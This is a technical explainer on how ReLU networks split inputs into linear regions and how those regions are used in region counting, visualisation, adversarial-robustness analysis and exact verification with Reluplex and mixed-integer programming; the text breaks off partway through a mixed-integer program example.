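# Linear pieces of ReLU networks: their use in verification, interpretability and attacks, and what carries over to transformers

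## How a ReLU network splits its inputs into linear pieces

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each unit computes a number and outputs it unchanged if it is positive, or outputs zero if it is negative. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and within each region it computes a single linear formula plus a constant. Researchers use these linear pieces to prove that a network behaves correctly on a whole range of inputs, to explain its decisions, to find small input changes that fool it, and to recover its secret parameters from its outputs. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain some operations that are not piecewise linear, so each of these methods has to be re-examined before it is applied to them.

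### Neurons, layers and ReLU

A neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, sums the products and adds a bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the pre-activation. Its output is σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, trace the idea to McCulloch and Pitts, who meant it as a model of biological neurons. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer. In a feedforward network, each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the layers before the final one are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs.

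If W is the matrix whose rows are the weights of one layer's neurons, and b the list of their biases, then the layer's pre-activations are Wx + b. A function of this form, a linear map plus a constant, is an affine map. Two affine maps in a row make another one, since

W2(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2W1)x + (W2b1 + b2).

Without activation functions, a network with a hundred layers could compute only a single affine map. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* to explain why networks need nonlinearity.

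ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, supplies it at very little cost: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Huchette and colleagues credit the function to a paper of 2000 by Hahnloser and colleagues and its first use in neural networks to Nair and Hinton in 2010. It displaced the S-shaped functions then in common use, partly because experiments showed that something this crude gave competitive results. (Many language models now use smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, which bend gradually where ReLU has a kink.)

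### A network small enough to write out

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one hidden layer of two neurons with pre-activations

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2.

Its output is f = 2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). A positive output means class A and a negative one means class B.

At the input (0.2, 0.6) the pre-activations are z1 = 0.8 and z2 = −0.4. ReLU keeps the 0.8 and turns the −0.4 into zero, so f = 2.5 − 0.8 − 0 = 1.7, and the answer is class A.

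On this input, ReLU multiplied z1 by 1 and z2 by 0. In general, a neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive, and ReLU multiplies it by 1; otherwise the neuron is off, and ReLU multiplies it by 0. (Authors differ on whether a neuron at exactly zero is on or off, but the output is the same either way.) An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. At (0.2, 0.6) the pattern is "z1 on, z2 off", and the network computes 2.5 − (x1 + x2) for every input with that pattern. Two neurons allow four patterns, and all four occur here.

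| Activation pattern | Inputs that produce it | Formula for f |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2.5 − 2x1 |
| Only z1 on | x1 + x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 |
| Only z2 on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 > 0 | 2.5 − x1 + x2 |
| Both off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 |

These are four quarter-planes, right of, above, below and left of the origin, with the two diagonals as borders. The formulas agree wherever two quarters meet, so the graph of f has creases there but no jumps. For instance, 2.5 − 2x1 equals 2.5 − x1 − x2 on the diagonal x1 = x2.

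### One affine map per pattern

The same collapse happens in a network of any size. Write the on/off states of a hidden layer as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Applying ReLU to the layer is then the same as multiplying by D. For one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, give the result as

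f(x) = W2 D W1 x + W2 D b1 + b2.

In the example network, W1 has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), W2 is the row (−1, −1), b1 is zero and b2 is 2.5. At (0.2, 0.6), the diagonal of D is (1, 0). Multiplying W2 by D gives (−1, 0), and multiplying that by W1 gives (−1, −1). Adding b2 gives the output 2.5 − x1 − x2, as in the table.

More layers put more factors in the product. With two hidden layers f(x) = Ax + c, where

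A = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 and c = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

Each bias passes through all the layers after its own, so c has more terms than A. This formula, called the local affine map, equals the network's output exactly for every input with the given pattern.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) point out in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* that one ordinary run of the network on x gives the D matrices, and that building A and c from them takes little extra work. A is the network's Jacobian, as Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) note in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes as each input changes, and each of its rows is the gradient of one output.

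However, the D matrices depend on x. If the input moves far enough, some neuron switches, its diagonal entry flips, and a different formula applies.

### Where each formula holds

An activation region is the set of all inputs with the same activation pattern. For a neuron in the first hidden layer with weights w and bias b, inputs in the region must satisfy w·x + b > 0 if the pattern has the neuron on, and w·x + b ≤ 0 if it has the neuron off. Each condition describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a line (in two dimensions), a plane (in three) or a hyperplane (in more).

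A deeper neuron's inputs have already passed through ReLUs, but the activation pattern fixes what those ReLUs do. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) explains that when the states of the preceding neurons are fixed, each pre-activation is a linear function of the input (affine if there are biases). Each hidden neuron therefore contributes one linear inequality in x, and the region is the set of inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities.

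*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) includes a network with two hidden layers that shows the steps. Its inputs are x and y. The three neurons in the first layer have pre-activations x, y and −y, and outputs h1, h2 and h3. The three neurons in the second layer have pre-activations −h1 + h2 − h3, h2 and h3. The network adds the first and third outputs of the second layer and subtracts the second. In the pattern used here, the first two neurons in each layer are on and the third is off.

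1. The first layer requires x > 0, y > 0 and −y ≤ 0. Its outputs are then x, y and 0.
2. The second layer's pre-activations become −x + y, y and 0, so the pattern requires y > x, y > 0 and 0 ≤ 0.
3. Of the six inequalities only x > 0 and y > x do any work. The region is a wedge between the vertical axis and the diagonal.
4. The output there is (−x + y) − y = −x.

Every activation region is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Along a segment, an affine function changes at a constant rate, so if it is positive at both ends it is positive in between, and likewise for "zero or less". All the inequalities that define the region therefore hold along the whole segment. A convex set with flat faces is called a polytope, and here it may extend to infinity, as the four quarters of the example network do. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks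 Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove convexity for every piecewise linear activation function, including leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

The linear pieces are convex even though the boundaries in a deep network can bend. In the network above, the first neuron of the second layer switches along the diagonal y = x when x is positive. When x is negative, the neuron that carries x is off, so the pre-activation reduces to y and the switch happens along the horizontal axis. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) follows earlier work in calling such a boundary a bent hyperplane. It bends only where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron. Within each region formed by the earlier layers it is straight, so it cuts that region into convex pieces.

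Some patterns have no region. Sattelberg and colleagues discuss a network in which one neuron turns on when x + y exceeds −1 and another when x + y exceeds 0. The second cannot be on while the first is off, because x + y would have to be both above 0 and below −1. So these two neurons give three regions, instead of the four in the example network.

### Activation regions are not quite linear regions

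Two different activation patterns can produce the same formula. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x. One neuron is on for positive x and the other for negative x, so the pattern changes at zero, but the slope of the output does not. It therefore helps to have a separate term, linear region, for a largest connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine map. A linear region can contain several activation regions. Hanin and Rolnick mention a common case in which every neuron in some layer is off. The earlier neurons then cannot affect the output, so all their regions merge.

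A linear region formed by merging activation regions may not be convex. The two-layer network of Stargalla and colleagues has seven activation regions (two of them half-lines) but only three linear regions, with formulas 0, −x and −y. The −y piece is the lower half-plane plus the wedge between the positive horizontal axis and the diagonal. It contains the points (−3, −1) and (5, 4) but not their midpoint (1, 1.5), where the network outputs −1 instead of −1.5.

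Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in the literature and traced small errors in published work to mixing them up. Huchette and colleagues, for example, define linear regions by which units are on, which makes them activation regions in the terms used here. Croce and colleagues likewise describe their "linear regions" with one half-space per hidden neuron. Even the definition of a piece as a "largest connected set" depends on whether the set must include its boundary. If it must, the piece with formula 0 in the two-layer network continues along the positive horizontal axis, through the inside of the −y piece, because both formulas give 0 there. Requiring open sets, which exclude their boundaries, avoids this.

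The distinction between activation regions and linear regions matters more for some uses than for others. Hanin and Rolnick show that for typical weights, most activation regions lie in different linear regions. In the example network, the four formulas all differ, so its activation regions are the same as its linear regions.

### Adversarial examples and two ways to measure a change

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change could make an image classifier err, and that the same change could cause errors in a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that such changes are deliberately chosen worst cases, and argued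 that networks are vulnerable to them because the networks behave largely linearly.

"Slightly" needs a number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the usual distances, of which two matter most here. For an original input x and a changed input x′:

- The Euclidean distance, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes (xi − x′i)². It can stay small when many coordinates each move a little.
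- The largest single change, written L∞, is the maximum of |xi − x′i|. It gives every pixel of an image the same budget and does not care how many pixels use it.

The choice of distance measure affects which change counts as smaller. At the earlier point (0.2, 0.6), f = 1.7 and the network answers class A, which we assume is correct for everything nearby. Raising x1 alone by 1.1 leads to (1.3, 0.6), where f = −0.1 and the answer flips to class B. Raising both coordinates by 0.9 leads to (1.1, 1.5), where f is also −0.1. The first move is shorter in Euclidean distance (1.1 against about 1.27), but the second is shorter when measured by the largest change to any one coordinate (0.9 against 1.1).

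These changes are large for such a small input, but real images have thousands of coordinates to spread a change over. Carlini and Wagner made the image classifier Inception v3 err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that for random convolutional networks with smooth activations, an input x with d coordinates typically has an adversarial example at a Euclidean distance of order ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the input's length. With 10,000 coordinates, that is a hundredth of the input's length, up to a constant factor. They credit earlier work with nearly the same bound for fully connected ReLU networks. Neither distance matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best.

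Someone verifying a network has to account for every region that overlaps a given set of inputs, while someone explaining a single decision mostly needs the region around that input and its local affine map. An attacker looks for the closest point, in any region, at which the network's answer changes. If the weights are secret, an attacker can instead look for the boundaries between regions and use them to recover the weights.

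## Finding, drawing and counting the regions

Running a network once on an input gives the activation pattern there and the inequalities that define the region around that input, one per hidden neuron. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons gives 1,000 inequalities, but many may be redundant because others imply them.

A slightly larger version of the example network shows how this happens. Write h1 and h2 for the outputs of its two neurons, and add a second hidden layer containing one neuron, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). At the input (0.2, 1.6), h1 is 1.8 and h2 is 0, so the new neuron's pre-activation is 0.8. The pattern is on, off, on, and the three inequalities are

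x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 − 1 > 0.

If x1 + x2 is greater than 1, it is also greater than 0, so the inequality x1 + x2 > 0 is redundant and the line x1 + x2 = 0 is not a face of the region.

Linear programming, the standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear inequalities, detects this automatically. To test x1 + x2 > 0, we remove it from the list and minimise x1 + x2 subject to the other two inequalities. The minimum is 1, so the removed inequality always holds when the other two do, and it can stay out. The same test on x1 + x2 − 1 > 0 gives a minimum of −1, so that inequality does exclude some inputs and has to go back in. Checking the whole list takes one linear program per neuron.

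### Walking from region to region

Crossing a face normally flips exactly one neuron. For example, crossing the line x1 + x2 = 1 from (0.2, 1.6) turns the new neuron off and leads to the region that contains (0.2, 0.6). A program can therefore list all the regions by starting in one, finding its faces, and flipping the neuron behind each face to get the neighbouring patterns. It repeats these steps for each new pattern until there are none left. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses this method, with a variant of the QuickHull algorithm to remove redundant inequalities and compute each region's corners.

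Sometimes several neurons flip at the same face. In the two-layer network from the previous section, crossing the left half of the horizontal axis flips five of the six neurons at once, because all five pre-activations are multiples of y there. A program that flipped only one of them would produce an activation pattern that matches no region. Such coincidences occur often in hand-built networks but almost never with random weights.

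*Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) tries every on/off assignment instead of walking. For n neurons there are 2ⁿ assignments, most of which never occur if the network has many neurons and few inputs. A walk visits only patterns that occur, and it can be limited to the relevant part of the input space. For example, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) visits only the regions that meet the boundary of a chosen set, and proves that the walk finds all of them if this boundary is connected.

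### How a boundary bends

Since a deeper neuron's boundary can bend where it crosses earlier ones, a program has to recompute it in every region of the earlier layers. For the new neuron, the four quarters of the example network give:

| Quarter | h1 + h2 − 1 | Where the new neuron switches |
|---|---|---|
| Right (both on) | 2x1 − 1 | x1 = 0.5 |
| Above (only z1 on) | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 = 1 |
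| Below (only z2 on) | x1 − x2 − 1 | x1 − x2 = 1 |
| Left (both off) | −1 | Nowhere |

The boundary runs from the upper left along x1 + x2 = 1 to the diagonal x1 = x2, which it meets at (0.5, 0.5). It bends there and runs straight down to the other diagonal at (0.5, −0.5), then bends again and continues towards the lower left. It cuts three of the quarters in two and misses the left one, so the number of activation regions rises from four to seven. Three neurons could have eight activation patterns, but the pattern with the new neuron on and the other two off never occurs.

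Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk (2024), in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, call these bends "folds". A formula gives each fold's angle from the weights and biases, but they note that it becomes unwieldy beyond two layers.

### SplineCam: an exact picture of a slice

We can't draw a partition of a space with thousands of dimensions, but we can draw a two-dimensional slice of it, which the regions divide into polygons. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes these polygons exactly, without sampling. The user chooses a polygonal area of the input space to examine, for example in the plane through three training images. Each first-layer hyperplane that meets this area crosses it in a straight line.

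1. It computes every point where two lines cross or where a line meets the polygon's edge.
2. It sorts the points along each line and joins neighbours, which produces a graph of corners and edges.
3. It traces the loops in the graph with a breadth-first search. Each loop outlines one region. The search uses every inner edge twice, once in each direction, because the edge borders two regions.
4. Inside each region, it uses the local affine map of the layers so far to draw the next layer's neurons as straight lines, and goes back to step 1.

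On the enlarged example network, the first pass would find the four quarters and the second would add the three lines from the table, each in its own quarter. After the hidden layers, applying the same step to the output neuron draws the decision boundary. The method also handles convolutions, skip connections, max-pooling and leaky ReLU. Hanin and Rolnick used a simpler procedure for their counts, adding neurons one at a time and splitting a region whenever the new neuron's pre-activation had different signs at two of the region's corners.

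The amount of computation depends mainly on how many lines cross the polygon, since n lines can cross each other at about n²/2 points. For a random one-layer network with 1,000 neurons and about 8,000 inputs, SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,000 regions. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. SplineCam can therefore be used on industrial-sized networks, but the slice may have to be small. Balestriero and colleagues leave an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices as future work.

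Researchers can also sample inputs that lie on an exact boundary. Humayun and colleagues did this for a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using the boundary between 2 and 3. Some samples clearly looked like a 3, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

### How many regions are possible

With one hidden layer, counting regions is the classical problem of how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut a d-dimensional space into. Pascanu and colleagues (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, used it as the starting point for comparing shallow and deep networks. The answer, known as Zaslavsky's theorem, is at most

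C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The count reaches this maximum if the hyperplanes are in general position, which rules out parallel pairs and unusual coincidences such as three lines through one point.

The formula for the number of regions, r(n, d), comes from adding hyperplanes one at a time. The existing n − 1 hyperplanes cut the new one into r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece splits one old region in two. So r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1), and the sum above satisfies this rule. With two inputs, two neurons give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions and three neurons give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When n is much larger than d, the count is close to nᵈ/d!.

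Depth allows far more, because a layer can send many different parts of the input space to the same outputs. For instance, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, which is the same for 3 and −3. If a later neuron switches when |x| reaches 3, it creates a boundary at both points. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, build networks that fold the input space many times in each layer. With n0 inputs and L hidden layers of n ≥ n0 neurons, the number of linear regions can be at least of the order

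(n/n0)^((L−1)·n0) · n^n0.

The number of regions a network can have grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a network with two inputs and four layers of eight neurons, each of the first three layers can fold each input axis into four segments, which repeats the pattern made by the later layers 4² = 16 times. The last layer can cut each copy into 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 pieces, giving 16³ × 37 = 151,552 regions in total. A single layer of 32 neurons with the same two inputs can produce at most 529.

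*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) quotes an upper bound on the number of regions in a deep network. The bound is the product of one Zaslavsky-type sum per layer, which here gives 37⁴, or about 1.9 million.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a given network's linear regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The formula above gives the count when the hyperplanes are in general position, so the hard cases must be networks whose hyperplanes are not. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one linear region is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can estimate the number to within an exponential factor.

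### How many regions there usually are

Networks with ordinary weights come nowhere near the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick consider a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, and random weights and biases. They prove that in any large enough cube the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most

(T·N)ᵈ/d!.

The constant T depends on how steep the neurons' pre-activations are and how tightly the biases cluster. The number of layers does not appear. The rougher estimate for the whole input space is Nᵈ/d!, about the same as for a single layer. For the 32 neurons above, this gives about 512 regions instead of 151,552.

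The reason is easiest to see with one input. A neuron creates a boundary each time its pre-activation crosses zero, so to create many boundaries, the pre-activation must repeatedly rise and fall through zero. This requires either very steep slopes or slopes precisely coordinated across many earlier neurons, with a bias at just the right level. Random weights rarely meet these conditions, and gradient-based training does not seem to produce them either.

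Hanin and Rolnick tried to increase the number of regions by training networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. A network with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, as expected. Training increased the number by no more than a small constant factor, whatever the learning rate. The theorem does not guarantee this, because T could grow during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental and comes from small models.

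For random networks with normally distributed weights, Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, replace the upper bound with an actual prediction along a line. A neuron in layer ℓ switches near position t with density

ρ(t) = √(A·B) / (π(A + B·t²)),

where A is the variance of its pre-activation at t = 0 and B is the variance of its slope. Integrating this over the line segment and adding up the neurons gives the expected number of kinks in the output. The prediction is exact for one hidden layer and approximate for more. In one of their settings, on the interval from −1 to 1, a first-layer neuron contributes half a kink on average, a second-layer neuron a third and a third-layer neuron 0.23. Two layers of 64 neurons should then give 54.3 linear pieces, and simulations gave 53.9.

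Even an accurate region count can overstate how nonlinear a network is. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites work from 2022 showing that many regions in trained networks have nearly the same affine map as their neighbours.

### What shape the regions have

A region could in principle have a face for every neuron, and Fan and colleagues construct networks in which this happens, but they found far fewer faces in ordinary networks. They trained a version of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and examined the regions around 200 random inputs. Removing redundant inequalities exactly is slow in 784 dimensions, so they used a sampling method called hit-and-run, which follows rays from the input in random directions and records the first boundary each ray hits. They found an average of 1,677 faces per region, out of a possible 26,796. This figure is rough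 because sampling can miss small faces and the inputs were random noise instead of digits.

Geometry alone explains much of this. In a single layer with many more neurons than inputs, each piece of a hyperplane is a face of two regions, and regions have about 2d faces on average, where d is the number of inputs. With 784 inputs that is 1,568, close to what Fan and colleagues measured. The same rule gives four sides in a two-dimensional slice, and SplineCam finds an average of about four for every architecture and dataset it tests. Fan and colleagues also show slices of MNIST networks that consist almost entirely of triangles and quadrilaterals. This is weaker evidence, because almost any slice with many crossing lines would look like that.

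### Where the regions go during training

Regions can move during training even if their total number hardly changes. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, studied small balls around individual inputs. Their algorithm finds each ball's unstable neurons, the ones that might switch somewhere inside it. If there are k of them, the ball meets at most 2ᵏ regions. They found that, on shrunken images of the digits 0 and 4, boundaries tended to move away from the training images during training. Even so, judging by these upper bounds, balls around training images tended to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points.

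Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed much longer training runs. Around each data point they placed pairs of probe points in 25 random perpendicular directions, and counted the neurons whose pre-activation had different signs at different probes. This count is approximate in deeper layers, where the neighbourhood becomes distorted. The count typically fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again.

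During the final fall, SplineCam pictures of a network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits showed region boundaries gathering around the decision boundary, leaving large regions around the training points. The network began to resist adversarial examples at about the same time, after roughly 10,000 training steps. Humayun and colleagues call this movement "region migration" and use it to explain grokking, in which a network improves on new data long after its training error is almost zero.

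Their own experiments show that the "always" in their title is too strong. With batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's values during training, migration was weaker or absent and the delayed robustness did not appear. They also say they have no theory of why the migration happens so late.

*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) gives a partial explanation. It defines local complexity as the average density of boundaries near the data when the biases receive a little random noise. Patel and Montúfar reproduce the late fall on MNIST and prove that, up to constants and small correction terms, this density limits how steep the network is on average around the data. A flatter function is harder to attack with small changes. However, the constants can change during training, and the paper leaves a detailed account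 of the training dynamics as an open problem.

Özkan and Hirsch tested the idea on different data with exact counts. They trained networks to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements and counted the neurons that switched along straight segments between patients' data points. With two layers of 64 neurons, training changed the counts as follows, averaged over 50 runs:

| Segment between | Change in switches |
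|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% |
| Two random points | −4.3% |

For the segments between patients, the direction of change was the same in all 50 runs. In a network with three hidden layers, the effect was strongest in the last layer. These results fit with boundaries moving away from the data and towards the border between classes, though they come from a single dataset. The gap between the two kinds of segment widened steadily and had nearly reached its full size after 150 to 300 passes through the data. This does not support the timing that Humayun and colleagues describe, in which the gap opens late.

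### When a full list is possible

The number of inputs matters more than the number of neurons. With 100 neurons in one layer, the maximum number of regions is:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 5 | about 79 million |
| 10 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 or more | 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰ |

Hanin and Rolnick estimate that a typical deep network with the same number of neurons has a similar number of regions. Listing every region is therefore realistic for networks with two or three inputs and up to a few hundred neurons, such as small controllers or networks that represent a shape in space. With five inputs it is already a large computation, and for an image classifier it is infeasible.

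For larger networks, a line is the easiest thing to study, because the number of pieces along it typically grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. In a two-dimensional slice, the number of pieces grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons, but a slice is better for seeing how regions and decision boundaries are arranged. Checking a line or a slice can't prove that an input is safe, since an adversarial example may lie just off it. A proof has to cover a full-dimensional neighbourhood of the input, and its difficulty depends on how many neurons are unstable there. With ten unstable neurons, a program can check every activation pattern, since there are at most 1,024, but with a hundred it can't list them all unless the network has few input variables, so it needs a way to rule out many patterns at once.

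## Turning a safety question into an exact search

A verification problem specifies a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. The verifier must decide whether any of these inputs produces an unsafe output. It should return either a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once, or a proof that none exists. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) states the problem this way and describes both sets by linear inequalities.

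Suppose the example network, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), should assign class A to every input in the square |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1. An output is unsafe if f(x) ≤ 0. For an image classifier, the input set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 0.1 in each pixel, and an output is unsafe if some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. Verifiers search for a counterexample, which is an input in the set that produces an unsafe output, so most report "SAT" (satisfiable) when they find one and "UNSAT" when they prove that none exists.

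### A finite number of linear programs

Testing can't settle the question, because the square contains infinitely many points. But the activation regions cut it into a few pieces, and f has a single affine formula on each. Membership of the square, membership of the region and the condition f ≤ 0 are all linear inequalities, so one linear program can decide whether a given region contains a counterexample. (The program can include the region's borders, since neighbouring formulas agree there.) For the example network, it is more informative to let each program find the smallest value of f:

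| Activation pattern | Formula for f | Smallest value in the square | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 | The right-hand edge, x1 = 1 |
| Only z1 on | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| Only z2 on | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 0.5 | (1, −1) |
| Both off | 2.5 | 2.5 | Everywhere |

The exact minimum of f on the square is therefore 0.5. This is above zero, so the network answers class A throughout.

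Any network has a finite number of activation patterns, so the same procedure always finishes with the right answer. But it may take a very long time, because 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem is in NP if someone with the right hint can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

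Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof and repaired them. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the evidence to be checked, but did not show that it can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Given the pattern, one linear program finds a counterexample or shows that the pattern has none, and standard results about linear programs bound the number of digits needed. Their argument also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have.

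The other half translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, and the problem is to find true/false values that satisfy every clause. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s).

The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 meaning true. Each clause adds a penalty of ReLU(1 − the sum of its three conditions), where "not p" counts as 1 − p. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the penalty is 1 when all three conditions fail and 0 otherwise.

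The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which mean neither true nor false. To discourage this, the network adds |p − ½| for each variable, which it computes as ReLU(½ − p) + ReLU(p − ½). This term reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The output is

y = |p − ½| + |q − ½| + |r − ½| + |s − ½| − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) − ReLU(p − q + r − 1) − ReLU(q − r − s).

With four variables, y can equal 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is zero. So asking whether y can reach 2 is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution. Here it has: q and r true, p and s false. (Networks like this one also make good tests for verifiers, because their author can know the right answer in advance.)

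The original proof tried to keep inputs close to 0 or 1 with a different requirement, that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) be at most ε for a small ε. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, including values far from both ends.

The network above has a single hidden layer of 11 neurons, so the problem is hard even without depth. Sälzer and Lange prove that it doesn't require unusual weights either, since it stays hard when every weight and bias is one of three numbers, one negative, one zero and one positive. However, NP-completeness only concerns the worst case. A trained network on a small input set may have very few patterns to check, and exact verifiers depend on this.

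### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may violate upper or lower limits, and the algorithm repairs these violations one at a time. Katz and colleagues extended the method to ReLUs. Their algorithm, Reluplex, gives each neuron two variables, a pre-activation z and an output h, and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z).

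1. If a variable is outside its limits, Reluplex moves it back and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true.
2. If some h does not equal ReLU(z), it changes one of the two to match the other.
3. If it has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.
4. It stops when nothing is left to repair, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has ended in a contradiction, which gives a proof.

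The search needs no split when the question is whether f can be 1 or less on the square. All variables start at zero except f, which starts at 2.5 and is too large. The search raises h1 to 1.5, which lowers f to 1. Since h1 no longer matches z1, the search also raises z1 to 1.5 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5. These inputs make z2 equal to 0.5, so the search raises h2 to 0.5, which lowers f to 0.5. All constraints now hold, and the search returns the input (1, 0.5).

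No such solution exists for f ≤ 0, so Reluplex has to split. If z1 is off, h1 is zero and f ≤ 0 would require h2 to be at least 2.5. But z2 never exceeds 2 on the square, so Reluplex can rule out this case without splitting on z2. If z1 is on, splitting on z2 gives two more cases, and a linear program rules out each of them. Reluplex therefore checks three cases instead of four.

The saving grows with the size of the network. Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable during the search, and a neuron whose limits lie on one side of zero doesn't need a split. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the neurons, the limits put each of the others on one side of zero. When a contradiction follows from an early split alone, Reluplex can also undo all the later splits at once.

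### Mixed-integer programming: one switch per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use one such variable, a, as an on/off switch for a neuron. If the pre-activation z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

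h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a is 1, the first and last conditions force h = z, and h ≥ 0 then ensures that z ≥ 0. When a is 0, the second and third force h = 0, and h ≥ z then ensures that z ≤ 0. The remaining condition in each case holds because z stays between l and u.

On the square, both pre-activations of the example network lie in [−2, 2]. The complete program is:

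- minimise 2.5 − h1 − h2
- subject to −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≤ 2a1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − a1)
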